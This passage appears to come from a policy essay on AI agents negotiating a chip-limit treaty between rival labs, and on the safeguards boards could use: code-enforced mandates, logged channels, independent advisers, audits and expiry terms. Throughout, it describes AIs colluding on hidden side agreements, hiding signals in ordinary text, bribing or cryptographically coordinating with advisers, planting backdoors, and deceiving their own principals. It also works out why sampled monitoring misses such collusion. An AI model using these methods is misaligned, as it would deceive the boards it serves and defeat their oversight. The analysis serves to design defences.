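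A mandate works only if something stops the AI from exceeding it. *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), from the IT company Cognizant, proposes enforcing the mandate with ordinary code that follows fixed rules, because a language model might reveal a secret limit or promise more than its owner permits. In the paper's demonstration, a traveller's agent deals with a hotel's agent, but the code works out whether the traveller's limit and the hotel's sealed bid allow a deal. The traveller must then approve the deal before any money changes hands.

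Similar code could reject a ceiling below 50,000 chips, but it couldn't recognise that a clause about "maintenance access" creates a new foothold. The AI can also do badly without breaking any rule. If Linden would have accepted 70,000 chips, an AI that settles for 50,000 has kept to its mandate but left Harrow with a ceiling 20,000 chips lower than it could have had. If Linden learns the mandate, it will offer exactly 50,000.

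The board also has to decide how hard the AI may push, since Linden may abandon a lopsided deal at the first opportunity. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, which the company wants to know before it lets its own agents bargain for people.

### Opening a channel

Harrow needs to be sure it is talking to Linden's AI and not an impostor seeking secrets. The Russian bank Sber has announced a network meant to solve this problem for companies. AiF's *Цифровые контракты. Российский бизнес переведет сделки в среду ИИ-агентов* reports that each agent must pass a check and act within the powers its company has granted, and that a digital signature shows whom it represents. The signature doesn't show whether the agent is loyal to that company.

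The boards then make the AIs use a single channel, write in ordinary language and keep a full record, with a copy for each board. This stops the AIs from openly writing a side agreement into their messages, and gives evidence if they later disagree about what they meant. According to AiF's *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*, the Russian fertiliser maker PhosAgro and an Indian partner had agents negotiate a purchase of chemicals and recorded the deal on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can secretly change. People monitored the process and approved the purchase.

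Somebody still has to read the record. If the AIs exchange 70,000 messages and each takes half a minute to read, one person would need about 15 weeks of full-time work. If one message in a hundred is suspicious, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a side agreement might take only one message, and the sample would have a 0.4% chance of including it. Another AI could read everything, but then the boards would have to trust that AI.

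Even a complete record can miss an understanding between the AIs, since they can match each other's behaviour without exchanging messages, as the price-fixing agents did. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that agents may hide signals in ordinary-looking text, that their messages may gradually become too hard for people to follow, and that the volume may overwhelm human overseers before they can intervene. The record is also a target for theft, because it contains both sides' bargaining positions.

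### Asking an AI that did not negotiate

The AIs return with a draft that sets the ceiling at 60,000 chips. An AI that had made a side agreement would recommend the draft, so the board should also ask an adviser that took no part in the talks. That adviser can catch a negotiator that misdescribes the terms, unless the adviser makes the same mistakes or joins in the deception.

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can keep AI advisers from colluding. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the argument from his earlier *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler proposes that AIs compete to find problems in possible plans, people use their advice to choose one, and separate AIs carry it out and monitor it. People wouldn't have to trust any one of these systems, because the others would be looking for its mistakes and lies.

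According to Drexler, collusion is easier when there are only a few AIs, they resemble one another and talk freely, and they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder among many different AIs when a single defector can ruin the scheme, little information passes between them, and each makes one decision without knowing much about the wider situation. Developers often have other reasons to prefer this second arrangement, such as that varied critics find more mistakes and that a system gives more stable results when it treats each question separately.

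Suppose an adviser who spots a dishonest clause would keep quiet 90% of the time. If twenty advisers spotted it and decided independently, they would all keep quiet only 12% of the time, but twenty copies that always decide alike would give no more protection than one adviser.

The negotiations meet nearly all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. There are only two AIs, they talk for weeks, and each inspects what the other does. The main obstacle to collusion is that rival laboratories built them. His argument therefore gives Harrow little reason to trust the negotiators, but a good reason to add advisers who take no part in the talks.

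### Could the advisers collude anyway?

*Proof of Collusion* argues that AIs with quite different goals could still collude. If they can read each other's code and prove what they will do, they could commit to a strategy that suits them both while appearing to argue honestly in front of people. The post suggests that cryptography could make this practical. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let an AI prove that it will keep a promise without revealing anything else about itself, and other methods would let the recipient check a very long proof by reading a few random pieces of it.

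Suppose the side agreement raises each negotiating AI's score from 1 to 3, as in the earlier example, so the two gain 4 points between them. Any adviser can expose them, and each adviser wants at least 0.5 points to keep quiet. The negotiators can bribe seven advisers and still come out ahead, but eight would use up the whole gain, and nine would leave them worse off than without the agreement.

Verifiable promises make the bribes more believable but no smaller. An adviser that doubts it will ever get its 0.5 points may report the offer, whereas one with proof may accept. A large enough group of advisers can still make collusion unprofitable, but the group must grow with the value of the side agreement. If that agreement were worth a thousand times as much, Harrow would need more than 8,000 advisers, or would have to reward each one far more for finding a fault.

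Harrow could instead use advisers with no goals that the negotiators could help them achieve. Drexler recommends something similar when he argues for systems that only answer questions and don't pursue goals of their own. This would answer the objection if it worked, but nobody can yet inspect a neural network and confirm that it has no goals beyond its task.

The collusion that *Proof of Collusion* describes also requires the AIs to have access to each other's code. Harrow can deny Linden's AI access to its advisers, and needn't tell the advisers who else is reviewing the draft. The negotiating AIs may need access to each other's code to make believable promises, which is another reason to separate negotiating from advising. Isolation can fail, though, as it did when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents shared a message board.

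Colluding AIs would have trust problems too. The post points out that an AI could hide a backdoor in its own code that others couldn't realistically find. One AI might retrain the other to remove any backdoor, without seeing the other's private details. But Harrow's engineers ought to notice if Linden's AI started retraining one of their systems.

### What the board votes on

The draft binds nobody until both boards approve it. This lets the directors reject a term they never authorised, but it helps less if they see only the finished deal. In the earlier example, the boards could see that the deal with the side agreement was better than no deal, but not that an open agreement would have been better still. Harrow's directors should therefore ask to see the drafts that the AIs dropped, and ask their adviser to look for better ones.

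The two boards must also approve the same terms. BNY's system let both sides confirm that they understood the proposed terms the same way before accepting them. Harrow and Linden could each have their own AI write a plain summary of the agreement, then exchange the summaries. If the summaries differ on what counts as entering a network, the boards have found an ambiguity, or possibly a lie, before it could do harm.

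A rushed vote can be worthless. If both AIs report that the offer expires at midnight, the directors may sign something they haven't read. The boards could prevent this by agreeing at the start that nobody can sign until 14 days after receiving the final text. In a real emergency, they could lose the deal because of the delay.

### Checking it together

While the agreement is in force, auditors from both laboratories check the channel's record against what each AI told its own board and against inspectors' chip counts. This could catch an AI that deceives only its own principal. In the 2026 scenario where three AIs divide up space, an auditor who knew what both Washington and Beijing had heard would have discovered that only Washington knew about the split. The audit can still fail if both AIs tell the same lie. Any outside evaluators who already test both laboratories' models could do some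 of the auditing.

Neither laboratory can do the audit alone. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, shared environments where several organisations agree on rules, and open networks where nobody is in charge. An agreement between Harrow and Linden would be of the second kind, in which no organisation can control the whole system and conflicting incentives cause new kinds of failure. But the Australian report leaves out cases where people break the rules they agreed to, which is what Harrow and Linden fear most.

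#### When the agreement harms customers

Both boards might be happy with a chip ceiling that raises the price of computing, so an audit by the boards would not protect their customers, but competition law might. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, of the law firm Linklaters, write that a company can't escape liability merely because an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to look at how the company designed and supervised the system, and whether the company could reasonably have predicted or prevented the harm.

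They think a company that never ordered a cartel could still get into trouble if its agents fix prices on their own, as agents did in the experiments, or if somebody plants hidden instructions in online content that lead competing agents to coordinate. They advise companies to build compliance into the system from the start, monitor its training data and prompts, and audit it.

The safeguards that keep Harrow's board in control would also help a regulator. If the record shows the two AIs discussing rental prices and the board approves the deal anyway, the directors can hardly claim they didn't know. A company that kept no record could have trouble showing that it supervised its AI. Harrow and Linden would be wise to show the draft to the competition authorities before voting on it.

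Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, consider agents that negotiate copyright licences for writers and the people who use their work. They treat collusion between agents as a market failure, as they do conflict and poor coordination. They want law, technical rules and supervising institutions to work together to correct such problems before they do widespread harm. This approach could suit two laboratories in the same country, but two rival states have no common authority to supervise them.

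### Ending it

An agreement with an expiry date ends unless both boards vote to renew it, so neither is stuck with a deal that has become harmful. If something goes wrong before the expiry date, either side can withdraw, giving the other enough notice to rebuild its defences.

A fixed end date encourages cheating. In the repeated game between Harrow and Linden, the threat of retaliation deters cheating if there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round. No round follows the final month, so both laboratories have a reason to cheat then. If each expects the other to do so, neither has much to lose by cheating the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

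The boards could avoid a known final month by voting every year on whether to add another year to the two-year agreement. As long as they keep voting yes, the end is always at least a year away. If either board votes no, the final month becomes known, but both laboratories have a year to prepare for it.

How easily the laboratories can leave an agreement also depends on its terms. Suppose each has 50 units of arms and they agree to scrap 30 each. Both then have 20, and when the agreement ends either can rebuild without anybody's permission. If each instead hands 30 units to an enforcer, the enforcer has 60. By the earlier rule that a side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the arms, Harrow would have a 25% chance of defeating the enforcer. Together, Harrow and Linden would have only a 40% chance, so they might be unable to end the arrangement even if both wanted to.

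A promise to forgo something therefore does less damage than a transfer of power to a new system if the AIs have misjudged it or hidden a flaw in it. Some losses would still be permanent. If Harrow removes a foothold and Linden then repairs the weakness that allowed it, Harrow can't get back in, and buying chips later won't recover two years of lost research. But Harrow could start again without overpowering anybody. The board could write this distinction into the mandate by letting its AI offer to give things up, but not to transfer power to a new system.

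### When every adviser recommends the deal

All these safeguards depend on people who can make up their own minds. Harrow's and Linden's directors may come to rely on AIs to tell them what the other side is planning, what the treaty means and whether the auditors did a good job. If all the AIs on both sides then recommend renewal, the directors have nothing to weigh against that advice, and the vote becomes a formality even though everyone has followed the procedure.

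People might rely on machines this way without any collusion. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, raised a related worry about armies in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). He said commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if there were no clear limits on which decisions people must make.

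Asking more AIs may not help much. Suppose half the drafts that reach Harrow's board are bad for Harrow. Three advisers always approve a good draft, and each independently misses the flaw in a bad one 20% of the time. All three miss it only 0.8% of the time, so a draft they all approve has less than a 1% chance of being bad. If there is also a 10% chance that the advisers share a fault, or a secret, that makes them approve everything, that chance rises to nearly 10%. With a hundred advisers it would still be about 9%.

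The boards have several possible replies:

- They can slip clauses they know to be bad into practice drafts and see whether the advisers object. This catches incompetent advisers, but not one that can tell a practice draft from a real one.
- They can copy an adviser before the first contact with Linden and keep the copy offline. The copy can't have made a deal during the talks, though it will know less than newer systems and might side with them without having to communicate.
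- Directors from the two laboratories can meet without their AIs. If each AI blamed the other side for insisting on the same clause, the directors would find out over lunch.

None of these can eliminate the chance of a shared fault, so it is better to limit how much the directors can lose by following bad advice. A 10% chance of a bad deal might be acceptable for a two-year ceiling on chips, but it would be reckless for a permanent enforcer. This protection weakens if the directors renew the agreement every time their AIs recommend it, because the series of short agreements then amounts to a permanent one.

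### What laboratories and states have done so far

As of December 2026, no laboratory or state appears to have announced that it lets its AI negotiate with a rival's, though a secret arrangement could easily have escaped notice. The agents that BNY, Microsoft and PhosAgro used acted for trading partners rather than rivals. Each side wanted what the other was selling or paying, and neither had to trust the other for years afterwards.

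People still negotiate between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, except that Washington calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it "AI".

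In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An agreed testing method would give joint auditors a starting point, and a working incident channel could carry a warning about a breach or a notice of withdrawal. But neither measure requires either country to give anything up. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit in Shenzhen that month took place only days after Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips, and that it brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

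Both governments say that people should stay in control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called at the summit for AI to remain under human control at all times. Bessent also said that Xi and President Trump had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such a rule would allow AIs to draft and monitor a treaty, but not to use weapons on their own to enforce it. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, so nobody can check either side's conduct against a text.

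Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked by a reporter what those would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. By contrast, BNY and Microsoft had a system for confirming that both sides understood the terms in the same way, even for trading government debt.
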